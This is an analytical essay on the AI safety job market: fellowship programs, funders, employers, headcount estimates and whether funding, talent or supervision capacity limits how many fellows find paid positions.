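# Paid positions for people trained in AI safety: funding, placement and attrition

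## Fellowships, employers and funders in AI safety

AI safety aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, whether through human misuse or by acting against its developers' intentions. Kairos and Constellation, which run training programs in AI safety, estimate that the field has only a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. Over the past few years, fellowships, which are short programs of mentored work, have become the usual way to enter the field. As fellowships have grown, critics have complained that they train more people than the field has jobs for, and that much of the training is therefore wasted.

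AI safety work falls roughly into technical research, policy and operations. Technical researchers study AI models directly. Some try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and others deliberately train small models to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. Policy work is more varied. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, counts legal research, lobbying, compliance and drafting internal rules at AI companies as policy. Operations staff handle contracts, payroll and recruitment. Their work overlaps with what the field calls fieldbuilding, which includes running fellowships, matching candidates with employers and advising donors. These jobs need different people, so a single count of "AI safety jobs" can hide that there are many junior researchers but no one to fill a head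 of operations post.

### One fellowship from start to finish

In a fellowship, the fellow does AI safety work under a mentor for weeks or months, usually on a stipend. MATS, a nonprofit that trains researchers, runs one of the best-known fellowships. Its ten-week Autumn 2026 program started in Berkeley and London on September 28 and finishes on December 4.

Applicants to MATS's *Autumn 2026* program had until June 7 to apply. According to the program page, applicants first choose among seven broad tracks, such as Empirical, Policy and Governance, or Biosecurity. Those who advance then apply to streams within a track, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Some mentors require interviews, coding tests or writing samples before they choose.

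The fellow then works 40 hours a week on a research project. A mentor, who may have a full-time job at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or a research nonprofit, gives the fellow at least one hour a week and answers messages in between. A research manager on the MATS staff also meets most fellows weekly to help with planning and any problems stalling the project. Practice differs by stream. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, pitch projects at the start, fellows try some out for about a week, and from the second week each fellow works with the person who pitched the chosen project. Fellows have traditionally submitted a research plan halfway through and presented their results at a symposium at the end.

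MATS pays each fellow $5,000 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. It also budgets $8,000 a month per fellow for compute, the processing time used to run experiments on AI models. Over ten weeks, the stipend totals about $11,500 and the compute budget about $18,400. For the twelve-week Winter 2027 program, MATS is raising the stipend to $6,400 a month and the compute budget to as much as $16,000 a month in technical streams.

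About two weeks after the main program, a fellow can start an extension of 6 to 12 months, with continued mentoring, $7,680 a month and more compute. The published figures for how many do so differ. According to the Autumn announcement, over 80 percent of fellows receive an extension, but the program page gives the figure as roughly 80 percent of those who applied for one. The Winter 2027 announcement also counts applicants, so the program page is probably right, and the share of all fellows must be lower if some never apply. In its call for the Summer 2026 cohort, MATS put the share who continue at about 75 percent. A fellow who takes the longest extension can spend more than a year on MATS stipends without holding a job.

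### The order of the programs

Few people begin their AI safety training at MATS. Kairos and Constellation describe a common path for researchers that starts with a BlueDot course, followed by ARENA (a bootcamp in the engineering skills used in safety research), SPAR, MATS, and then a junior research post.

Participants in the introductory programs mainly study, so these programs are not fellowships in the sense above. BlueDot Impact runs online courses of 25 to 40 hours and claims more than 10,000 alumni. Its cohort courses are free, with discussion groups of about eight, and most students can choose between five intensive days and five part-time weeks. ML4Good runs free eight-day residential bootcamps, with one track for technical people and another for governance and strategy. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* comes closer to a fellowship, since participants spend 25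 hours on their own project and check in weekly with an expert.

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs each participant with a mentor for a three-month remote project that typically takes 5 to 20 hours a week. It offered more than 130 projects in its Spring 2026 round and admits both undergraduates and working professionals. Participants are volunteers, according to SPAR's 2025 *Mentor* listing, so most presumably fit the project around a degree or a job.

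Christopher Clay defined late-stage programs as those that could lead straight to employment. He reviewed the profiles of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine such fellowships, including MATS, GovAI for governance research, the Talos Network and Tarbell. Some employers run their own fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Its fellowships currently last four months and come with mentoring from its own researchers and about $15,000 a month in compute. Anthropic has since hired over 35 percent of the fellows from past cohorts, so for some of them the fellowship works as a long job trial.

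No step on this path is required. MATS does not require prior experience in AI safety, and Anthropic does not require a doctorate or published papers. But by Żurek's count, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and a finished SPAR project at least gives an applicant completed work to show.

People who want to do work other than research have a much less established path into AI safety. Kairos and Constellation count about 20 fellowships for researchers and roughly seven for everyone else. They say a future program manager typically runs a university AI safety group and then hopes a fieldbuilding organization will hire them. To address this, their Generator Residency offered 15 to 30 people seeking non-research roles a three-month program in the summer of 2026.

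All this makes the number of people who finish fellowships hard to interpret. SPAR calls its spring round the largest of any AI safety research fellowship, and by number of projects it may well be. But a student who gave SPAR five hours a week may not be looking for a job, whereas a MATS fellow who spent ten weeks on the program full-time probably is.

### Employers and funders

Fellows who look for a job afterwards have four main kinds of employer:

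- AI companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have safety teams of their own.
- Nonprofits, which range from research groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center to policy organizations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and include the organizations that run the fellowships.
- Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Commission.
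- Universities, among them Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and MIT, whose researchers also mentor in SPAR.

Not every fellow can take a job at these employers. Żurek points out that people in policy posts often need to be in Washington or Brussels, and that some government roles require citizenship, a security clearance, or a law or policy degree.

Companies pay their safety teams out of their own budgets, and governments pay their institutes from public money. Nonprofits mostly depend on philanthropy, and so do many of the fellowships. The funders that come up most often are these:

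- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which on Żurek's estimate supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in the field.
- Longview Philanthropy, which went from 4 grantmakers (the people who decide what a funder pays for) to 10 within a year.
- The Astralis Foundation, whose head of AI strategy, Julian Hazell, used to make grants at Coefficient Giving.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which its parent, EA Funds, is closing while it launches a new Transformative AI Fund.

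Żurek notes that constraints on Coefficient Giving's positioning keep it from funding whole groups of projects. Because the field relies so heavily on this one funder, a nonprofit in one of those groups can run short of money to pay staff in a year when the field as a whole has plenty.

### Stipends, grants and salaries

Paid positions come under three arrangements. One is a stipend, an allowance that a program gives its participants for the length of the program without employing them. In the call for its first cohort of fellows, Anthropic told applicants that it would not officially employ them, though it expected them to work 40 hours a week for six months.

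A grant is money that a funder gives to a person or organization for a stated purpose and period. A researcher working alone can live on a small grant for some months, and a nonprofit can use a large one to hire staff.

A salary is regular pay from an employer, under a contract that normally runs until one side ends it. Nonprofits often pay salaries out of grants, so even a job with an open-ended contract may end if a grant is not renewed.

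"Paid position" here means a salaried AI safety job that is not set to end within months. Stipends and short grants do not count. MATS extensions are a borderline case because they pay $7,680 a month, or about $92,000 over a year, and a fellow doing full-time research on one works much like a junior employee. They are excluded because the funding ends on a known date, after which the fellow has to look for work. Counting extensions as jobs would make the measured shortage much smaller.

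### The argument in five premises

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an employer partway through a hiring round called for more employers, estimating that many more candidates met a reasonable bar than the organization could hire, enough to start a handful of new organizations. More recently, the shortage of jobs has been used as an argument against training more people. *TilmanR's Shortform*, posted on a discussion forum, argued that the field should create new programs for people whom MATS and similar programs do not reach. A reader objected that "there is still a bottleneck around (paid) positions as the field is funding constrained". The reader added that if no job follows soon after a program, most people will probably lose the skills they gained, drop out of the field, or both, which would cancel the effort of training them.

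Set out in full, with the conclusion that a donor might draw from it, the argument runs:

1. More people finish fellowships than there are paid positions for them.
2. Money is what limits the number of paid positions.
3. Fellows who find no paid position leave the field.
4. What they learned is then lost to it.
5. So an extra dollar does more as a salary than as a training place.

The reader asserted the middle three claims and assumed the first. The fifth goes beyond the reader's objection because it compares two uses of money, while the reader only called one of them wasteful.

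Money may not be what limits the number of useful positions in AI safety. If a nonprofit has no senior researcher free to supervise anyone, a donor who funds two more junior salaries creates no useful positions, however many fellows are waiting. Kairos and Constellation hold something close to this view of the whole field: "Our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people." They sell a remedy for the shortage they describe, which is a reason for some caution. But the interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* also suggest that a lack of money isn't the whole explanation. They describe organizations that advertise a role, receive hundreds of applications and still leave it open for months, even though they presumably had the money for the salary when they advertised.

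The number of unplaced fellows who leave AI safety is also easy to overstate. A survey that records only current employers would wrongly count a fellow who takes a software job in the autumn and applies again in the spring as having left. Fellows who do leave for a ministry or to work on an AI company's ordinary products may still use their training, perhaps to the benefit of safety. Someone who stays but spends a year on applications may get out of practice.

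Even if the first four premises were true, the fifth would not follow without a comparison of costs. A ten-week place in the Autumn program costs MATS about $30,000 in stipend and compute, before housing, travel and staff. A year of stipend and compute at its extension rates costs about $188,000, and that still covers a stipend rather than a salary. A donor who pays for one year of work therefore gives up roughly six training places. Which is the better use of the money depends on how many of those six people would have found a position and how much the field would have gained from having them.

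## What it means for money, talent or jobs to be the bottleneck

Someone who calls money the bottleneck in AI safety usually means that more money would put more people to work. The same goes for talent and jobs. These claims can be tested by asking, separately, whether an organization would hire one more person if a donor paid for another salary, if another qualified candidate applied, or if another senior researcher had time to supervise. Whichever addition would lead to another hire is the bottleneck.

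The total number of applicants and total spending don't show whether money, talent or jobs are the bottleneck. A field with thousands of applicants can be short of candidates if few of them can do the work, and a field that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year can still be short of money.

### A simple model

To hire a junior researcher, an organization needs a salary, a supervisor with time to spare and a candidate who is good enough. If every hire takes one of each, the number of hires is the smallest of the three totals:

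hires = min(funded salaries, supervision places, candidates who meet the bar)

A supervision place is a senior person's capacity to supervise one new junior hire. In an invented field with 300 funded salaries, 200 supervision places and 250 qualified candidates, organizations hire 200 people. Fifty qualified candidates are left without a job, even though the money for 100 salaries is unspent.

Suppose there is funding for 300 salaries and there are 250 candidates, but supervisors have room for only 200 juniors. Funding another salary or training another candidate would not lead to another hire, while adding a supervisor with room for four juniors would lead to four. Twelve such supervisors would bring the total to 248, leaving only two candidates for a thirteenth. After that, the field would be short of candidates, and more training would help.

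Money can still change a lot if it buys supervision. Suppose a junior salary costs $150,000 and a supervisor costs $300,000 (these figures are also invented). A donor could spend $3 million on 20 more junior salaries and get no additional hires. The same sum would pay for ten supervisors, who could take on 40 juniors whose salaries are already funded, at $75,000 per additional junior. But the supervisors have to be new to the field, or at least new to supervising. If one AI safety nonprofit hires them from another, where each already had four juniors, the total number of juniors stays at 200.

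The model is crude because it treats the three inputs as independent. An organization short of supervisors may accept only candidates who need little guidance, which looks like a shortage of qualified people but would be fixed by more supervision. Cutting training now might also leave the field with fewer supervisors later, because some of today's fellows could supervise others in a few years.

### How vacancies and unplaced candidates coexist

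Now suppose that the invented field has two kinds of work and that no candidate qualifies for both:

| | Research | Operations and management | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded salaries | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Supervision places | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Candidates who meet the bar | 230 | 20 | 250 |
| Hires | 150 | 20 | 170 |

The totals haven't changed, but organizations now make 170 hires instead of 200. Eighty qualified researchers have no job, while 80 funded posts in operations and management are unfilled, 30 of them with a supervisor ready. Someone who knew only the researchers would conclude that the field trains too many people, even though a hiring manager in operations would say too few.

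The two kinds of work also depend on each other. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek argues that a good head of operations might allow an organization to hire several more researchers. If so, the quickest way to employ some of the 80 researchers could be to train a head of operations.

Candidates and employers can also fail to find each other. In a comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a machine learning engineer who had led a team described a year and a half of rejections from AI safety employers. The engineer later added that the post had led to "a good position", which applying in the usual way had not turned up.

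### Four reasons for the same rejection

A fellow whom four employers turn down may get four nearly identical emails for quite different reasons.

An employer may have no money for another position. In September 2023, Thomas Kwa wrote in a reply to *There should be more AI safety orgs* that he had heard the Center for AI Safety was not hiring because it lacked funds, and that FAR, another research nonprofit, would hire only one research engineer in the coming months. If money was the only obstacle, a donation covering one salary would have led to a hire at either organization.

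Another employer may have the money but nobody free to supervise a new hire. This problem came up in interviews that MATS Research held with hiring managers and others in late 2025. In that case, a donated salary or a slightly better application won't help unless the fellow can work almost alone.

Sometimes a job is open but requires skills that the candidates don't have. According to *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, research managers are hard to find, partly because people drawn to AI safety would rather do research than manage it. Executives are scarce too. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of listings on the 80,000 Hours job board, found that leadership posts most often combine management with operations, strategy or policy, and that research skills matter little for them.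 Employers also differ in what they want from researchers. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), a MATS report based on 31 interviews, found that growing AI companies wanted experienced experimenters, while organizations of 10 to 30 people also prioritized good managers and communicators. A fellow who has spent a year running experiments may therefore suit a growing company but not a smaller organization.

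Finally, the fellow may have the right kind of skills but not enough of them. Żurek has heard that for many generalist openings, almost none of the applicants meet the employer's expectations. Even fellowships have this sort of problem, and she finds that many accept fewer people than they have room for.

An applicant can be good enough for a job and still lose it to a stronger candidate. Marius Hobbhahn applied for several AI safety jobs in 2022, reached the final stages more than once and got no offer. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he wrote that all of those organizations had made the right choice. They filled the jobs with other people, so they lost no hire by rejecting him. He needed a second opening, and a shortage of money or supervisors could explain why there wasn't one. By the time he wrote about it, he had founded his own organization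 and run perhaps 70 to 100 interviews that year. A rejection in one hiring round is therefore weak evidence that a person has nothing to contribute.

### Money or talent

The dispute over what the field lacks grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and counts AI safety among its main causes. The wiki entry *Constraints on effective altruism* explains the usual terms with two ten-person organizations. One has $5 million a year but has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire, so it is short of talent. The other has less than $1 million, barely covers its costs and can't afford the suitable people who approach it, so it is short of money. The entry treats these as the ends of a spectrum.

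An organization with money and good applicants but no free supervisor isn't clearly short of either money or talent. Its shortage is easily counted as one of talent because supervisors are talented people too, so "AI safety needs talent" can be true while talented juniors can't find work.

The same entry cites a 2014 essay by Vipul Naik, who suggested that organizations complaining of a talent shortage might not be paying enough. If a higher salary would bring in a suitable candidate, the organization is short of money rather than talent.

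In 2015, 80,000 Hours argued in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that talent was a more pressing bottleneck than money. By 2018 it thought the term "talent gap" had confused people, and it explained in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* that a cause is usually short of specific skills rather than talent in general. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours later said that organizational capacity and management were also in short supply.

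The amount of money also changed. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd judged that high investment returns and the creation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to the movement, had left funding even further ahead of people than in 2015. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and less than a year later Kwa relayed reports of hiring freezes. A statement about what the field lacks therefore needs a date. The older statements in this dispute also mostly concern effective altruism as a whole.

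### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (September 2023), Hobbhahn argued that capable people were going unhired, that existing organizations would not grow fast enough to employ them, and that starting new ones would cost little even if more than half failed. He also thought funders would probably pay for them. He called the piece "certainly biased" because he had just founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

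His best guess was that capable people outnumbered available places by 2 to 20 times, though he said he had no solid method. The low figure roughly covers people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of being employed, and the high figure covers those who could do so within half a year with decent mentorship. Many employers lack that mentorship, so the high figure mostly measures how many people could become useful if there were more supervisors, and the low figure is better evidence of a shortage of jobs. Both figures rest on his impressions of people whom Apollo, the fellowships and the AI companies had rejected, so someone who applied to five of these could easily be counted five times.

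One reader wondered why some advertised salaries were so high if the pool of candidates was so large. Competition from technology companies might explain it, or the pool might look large to Hobbhahn but contain few people whom other employers would hire.

To support the claim about growth, Hobbhahn compared AI safety with the Manhattan Project, which he put at 130,000 people, and the Apollo program, at 400,000. He assumed that 100 to 500 people were working full-time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Reaching the scale of those projects would take roughly a thousandfold increase, or about 15 years of growing tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected transformative AI sooner and preferred tenfold growth every two years, which he thought a handful of existing organizations could not manage. The calculation depends on the comparison, and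 he labeled that part of the post fairly speculative.

Ben West objected that most people who could found an organization could also be managers at an existing one, where they would probably do more good. Hobbhahn answered that existing organizations were hiring too slowly for such a person to build a team quickly. This puzzled West, because the standard assumption is that large and small companies grow by similar percentages, so large ones add more people. Another reader, who had talked to staff at several AI safety organizations, thought growth was harder than it looked because bigger organizations are harder to coordinate and one team's mistakes can damage the others' reputations.

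Hobbhahn thought little would be lost if an organization failed, because many of its staff would otherwise have done no safety work and could use their experience elsewhere. He anticipated the objection that mentors were the real bottleneck. He agreed that mentors were scarce, but argued that people become mentors by mentoring, that some juniors already had management experience from other fields, and that many senior people at AI companies had little reason to take on newcomers. A new group without its own research ideas could spend a year repeating or extending other people's work.

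In the terms of the simple model, Hobbhahn claims that a new organization creates supervision places as well as salaries, and much of his case depends on this. He supported it by saying that he knew many people without leadership experience whom he would trust to run a team of three to ten. If he is right, a donor who funds a founder is also paying for supervision, but if inexperienced founders supervise badly, the people whose salaries the donor funds may learn little.

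He was less sure about money, and titled that part of the post "The funding exists (maybe?)". He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year. Ajeya Cotra, who then funded technical safety research at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), replied that her employer wanted to spend more on AI safety. But she was the only person there working primarily on technical research grants, she had no team yet, and she set a higher bar for starting an organization than for supporting the same person's training. More money for Open Philanthropy would therefore have done little for a new founder that month, while another grantmaker might have helped a lot.

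Linch, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast described his own fund as short of both money and strategic direction. He expected it to favor independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations even if it doubled its fundraising. More money for the fund would mainly have funded short grants rather than paid positions.

Kwa thought the hiring freezes showed that funding was a bottleneck. Vaidehi Agarwalla replied that an organization's inability to hire shows this only if its work is valuable enough to justify more staff. Kwa later edited his comment to say that the impact of these organizations was too uncertain to be sure that funding was a bottleneck. Agarwalla's condition applies to the marginal test generally, because an extra hire adds little if the job itself has little value.

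Hobbhahn said he would be happy to see more training programs alongside the new employers. But in a February 2026 forum discussion, *80,000 Hours says we need more people — so why do top candidates still struggle to land roles?*, Nick Laing asked whether the field needs more jobs before it urges more people to join, if its organizations lack the management capacity to absorb them. In a field like the invented one above, recruiting more junior researchers would only lengthen the queue, but recruiting experienced managers would shorten it.

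## How many people finish fellowships and how many jobs are open

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. She also found roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and her best guess was that their graduates numbered "in the mid-hundreds". She did not explain which programs the technical total includes or how she counted their fellows, and she attributed her acceptance rates to research she had not yet published.

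That total probably includes many part-time participants. MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026 and is moving to three cohorts a year, which would mean about 380 fellows a year if each cohort were that size. Anthropic has taken a little over 200 fellows since early 2025. Pivotal (2026), which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, takes about 25 people at a time and has 129 alumni from seven cohorts. Even if a dozen programs of Pivotal's size each ran two or three times a year, they would bring the sum with MATS and Anthropic to only about 1,250. Remote, part-time programs such as SPAR could easily account for the rest.

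Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, but some programs accept more. Pivotal reports accepting around 3 percent and gives a range of 1 to 5 percent for similar programs. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), one of a set of unsigned analyses of MATS admissions data, 5.7 percent of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 received an offer. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag put SPAR's rate at around 18 percent in fall 2025 and believed that ERA, another research fellowship, made offers to about 1 percent. In an earlier summer, ERA took 31 people from 631 applications, or 5 percent.

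Applications to MATS have grown faster than places. Completed applications rose 52 percent, from 1,454 for summer 2025 to 2,210 for summer 2026, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). Places grew by about 29 percent, from the 98 fellows in MATS's *Summer 2025* cohort to 126 offers a year later. By contrast, one participant in the discussion of *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guessed that acceptance rates had barely changed in two years because programs had grown as fast as interest in them.

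### How many people the field employs

There is no reliable count of people working in AI safety in 2026, and Żurek listed this among the figures she most wanted someone to publish. The nearest substitute is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, from September 2025. He estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, counting part-time staff as fractions of a full-time person.

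McAleese listed every organization he could find and estimated its staff from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, which he called "an intuitive guess". He estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff and Google DeepMind had 30, though a reader thought DeepMind had more than 40. He counted only teams that work on safety full-time, so he may have left out company researchers who spend half the week on it.

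Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years were consistently higher than in his 2022 estimate. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, he is probably missing 50 to 100 percent of today's number as well. McAleese replied that he had added organizations but had also changed an assumption. His new model assumes that each organization has had its current number of staff every year since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010.

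That assumption overstates the field's past size and understates its growth. In McAleese's models, technical staff grow by 21 percent a year and other staff by about 30 percent. His separate totals of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply growth of about 40 percent a year, which is too high if the 2022 list missed organizations that already existed. The true rate is probably between these figures. Kairos and Constellation's estimate of a few thousand researchers is far more than double McAleese's technical count, perhaps because it includes people who work on safety only part of the time.

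### How many jobs employers advertise

The most useful record of openings is the 80,000 Hours job board, which listed an average of 63 AI roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024 (80,000 Hours, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, 2025). Some of the increase may come from staff getting better at finding jobs to list.

Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers March 2023 to March 2026. If its count includes the same kinds of jobs as the monthly averages, subtracting the postings from 2023 and 2024 leaves about 1,800 for the last 14 months, or roughly 125 a month and 1,500 a year. Barnes's *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (2025) mentions more than 300 open AI safety roles on the board that September. At 125 new postings a month, a typical listing would stay up for about two and a half months.

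A field of 1,100 people that grows by a quarter or a third each year can't fill 1,500 jobs annually unless its staff leave at a very high rate. Some postings are duplicates, but others cover several hires, and some jobs are never posted on the board. The board also covers more kinds of work than McAleese did. For example, nearly half of the 645 postings from AI companies asked for information security skills. But the UK's AI Security Institute alone posted 215 positions in three years, and McAleese counted 75 staff there. His headcount is therefore probably too low, as his reader suspected.

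Many of these jobs wouldn't suit someone fresh from a research fellowship. Żurek found that 43 percent of postings, or about 520 a year, were tagged as research, and about a quarter of those were also tagged as policy. Most openings on the board are for people with one to nine years of experience, and 80,000 Hours finds few entry-level openings. It often hears from employers who are eager to hire more senior people but may not advertise for them.

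### Fellows per opening

Growth of 21 percent on 600 technical staff creates about 126 new jobs a year, or one for every 16 to 20 technical fellows. Governance has several hundred fellows and about 150 new jobs, or roughly three fellows per job. These ratios overstate the competition because they include fellows who aren't looking for work and omit jobs that open when someone leaves.

Repeat fellows must first be subtracted from the year's total, because someone who finishes SPAR in the spring and MATS in the autumn is counted twice but needs only one job. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay found 13 people who had gone directly between those two programs and another 13 who had gone directly between GovAI and ERA. At PIBBSS, an interdisciplinary fellowship, 8 of the 31 people in his data had done another fellowship.

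Students who return to a degree don't need a job yet, and neither do people who keep the one they already have. The MATS analyses describe the share of applicants enrolled in a degree as stable but give no number, so the table below uses guesses for both groups.

On the demand side, McAleese gives no turnover rate, so 10 to 20 percent a year is also a guess, as is the share of openings that a fellow could plausibly fill. Headcount is McAleese's 1,100 in the worst case, 50 percent higher in the middle case because one of his readers thought he might have missed that many, and double his figure in the best case.

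| | Best case for fellows | Middle case | Worst case for fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships completed in a year | 2,400 | 2,750 | 3,100 |
| Repeats | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Of the rest, returning to a degree | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| Of the rest, keeping a current job | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Fellows looking for a job | 810 | 1,390 | 2,250 |
| People employed in the field | 2,200 | 1,650 | 1,100 |
| New positions, as a share of staff | 40% | 30% | 25% |
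| Departures to replace, as a share of staff | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Openings that suit a fellow | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| Number of such openings | 920 | 410 | 150 |
| Fellows per opening | 0.9 | 3.4 | 15 |

In the middle case, 20 percent of the 2,750 completed fellowships are repeats, which leaves 2,200 people. Of these, 30 percent go back to a degree, which leaves 1,540, and 10 percent of the rest keep their jobs, which leaves about 1,390. A field of 1,650 people that grows by 30 percent and replaces 15 percent of its staff makes about 740 hires. If 55 percent of those jobs suit a fellow, there are about 410 openings, or one for every 3.4 of the remaining fellows.

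Both outer cases are unlikely because each needs every assumption to be off in the same direction. Within the table's ranges, the field's headcount affects the ratio most. With everything else at its middle value, doubling the headcount from 1,100 to 2,200 cuts the ratio from 5.1 to 2.5. If Kairos and Constellation are right and the field employs, say, 4,000 people, the ratio falls to 1.4. The share of openings that suit a fellow matters nearly as much, moving the ratio between 2.7 and 4.7.

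The job board provides a rough check that doesn't depend on headcount. If 1,500 postings a year led to 1,200 hires, and 55 percent of those jobs suited fellows, there would be 660 suitable openings a year, or about one for every two fellows in the middle case.

Premise 1 is therefore probably true, with perhaps two to four fellows looking for work per suitable opening, but a better headcount could bring the two numbers close to equal. The ratio would be higher if the calculation included fellows from earlier years who are still applying and separately accounted for experienced outsiders who compete for the same jobs. MATS extensions have the opposite effect for now, because a fellow who takes one in 2026 may not need a job until 2027.

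### Why hundreds of applicants don't mean hundreds of spare candidates

People often infer a much larger surplus from the hundreds of applications that a single AI safety job can attract. But the number of applicants per job depends on how many applications each person sends:

applicants per job = (job seekers ÷ jobs) × applications per job seeker

Suppose 300 people are looking for work, there are 300 jobs, and each person applies for 100 of them. Each employer receives an average of 100 applications for one job and rejects all but one, even though there is a job for everyone. With 3.4 job seekers per job, as in the middle case, each person would need to send only 30 applications for employers to receive about 100 per job.

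People also apply repeatedly for fellowships. One applicant, yeedrag, applied to seven programs, spent about 63 hours on the applications and tests, and received three offers. Some people reapply to the same program. About 26 percent of MATS's summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), another of the MATS analyses.

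Many applicants also fall short of what the program or employer needs. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* divides rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, long shots, and people who applied to the wrong kind of program. Only the near misses are clearly surplus candidates who would have been accepted if there had been more openings. Someone who wants to do policy work but applies to a technical fellowship might be excellent elsewhere, so it would be a mistake to count them as a surplus technical researcher.

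The number of qualified candidates per place at MATS depends heavily on where the bar is set. The summer 2026 program had 17 applicants per offer. Mentors invited 519 applicants, or about four per offer, to a work test or an interview. They ranked only 189 as people they might take, or 1.5 per offer. The 63 who were ranked but received no offer, one for every two offers made, went on a waitlist.

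The estimate of one spare candidate for every two places is probably too low, since mentors may stop ranking people once they have enough good ones. According to the overview of the MATS analyses, application materials explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, so MATS probably also turned away some people who would have done well. Among returning applicants, 15.2 percent were on a mentor's list, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Some returning applicants had presumably improved since their last attempt, though people who expected to fail again may not have reapplied, which would also raise the rate.

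## Whether money limits the number of paid positions

There are perhaps two to four fellows looking for work per suitable opening, and premise 2 is that a lack of money keeps the number of openings down. This was broadly true of many AI safety nonprofits in 2023. By 2026 the largest funder had more money for AI safety than its staff could find ways to spend, although individuals and small new projects could still go without funding.

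Premise 2 applies mainly to nonprofits, since AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute don't depend on donors. Those employers account for about 860 of the 3,654 job postings that Żurek analyzed, or nearly a quarter.

### From $9 million to $1 billion a year

Philanthropists spent very little on AI safety until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects early estimates of about $9 million in 2017, $40 million in 2019, and between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. These figures are only rough because the methods differ. Few funders made grants in the field when the Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017.

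FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, then became a funder but shut down when the exchange collapsed in late 2022. In a 2023 organisational update, EA Funds noted that many projects now had to spend more time raising money. Its Long-Term Future Fund could have put $1 million a month into projects that met its standard, but it expected only $120,000 a month in donations. Open Philanthropy had promised $2 for every $1 donated, which brought the expected total to $360,000 a month and left a shortfall of about $640,000.

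Part of this gap came from a decision by Open Philanthropy, which still had money and had supplied a substantial share of the fund's budget. It replaced its fixed grant with the match, capped at $3.5 million over six months, to make the fund less dependent on it. EA Funds also blamed weak technology and cryptocurrency prices for a fall in other donations. Even then, EA Funds was finding it hard to hire fund managers.

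Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has since increased its spending greatly. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) expected it to direct about $1 billion to AI work that year from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. It was also advising dozens of other funders, some of which had billions of their own. If half of the $1 billion paid for staff, at $250,000 a year each including overheads (both figures are guesses), it would support 2,000 people. That is nearly twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025.

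Established nonprofits can now receive very large grants. For example, Redwood Research has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

### The funds for small projects

In August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it was closing. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000 each. That would support one fellow for about five and a half months at the rate MATS pays during an extension. Most of these grants were therefore too small to have created paid positions directly, though several organizations that now employ people got their first money from the fund.

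EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* does not list lack of money among the reasons for closing the fund. Caleb Parikh, who led it, wrote that he and the other managers had competing work that they thought more useful. Many of the grants he most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy advocacy, were also legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the fund. These grants took so much time that he began to limit what he would consider. He also wrote that other grantmakers now run large programs in areas where few others once made grants.

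The fund had about $3.7 million left. It is giving roughly $0.9 million to its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, and the rest to existing applicants and other projects. EA Funds describes the new fund's starting grant as about $1 million and expects most of the new fund's grants to be below $150,000. At $150,000 each, the starting money would pay for six or seven projects. The new fund says it could use several times more. It has a reason to say so because it is raising money, but it is probably right given how little it has to start with.

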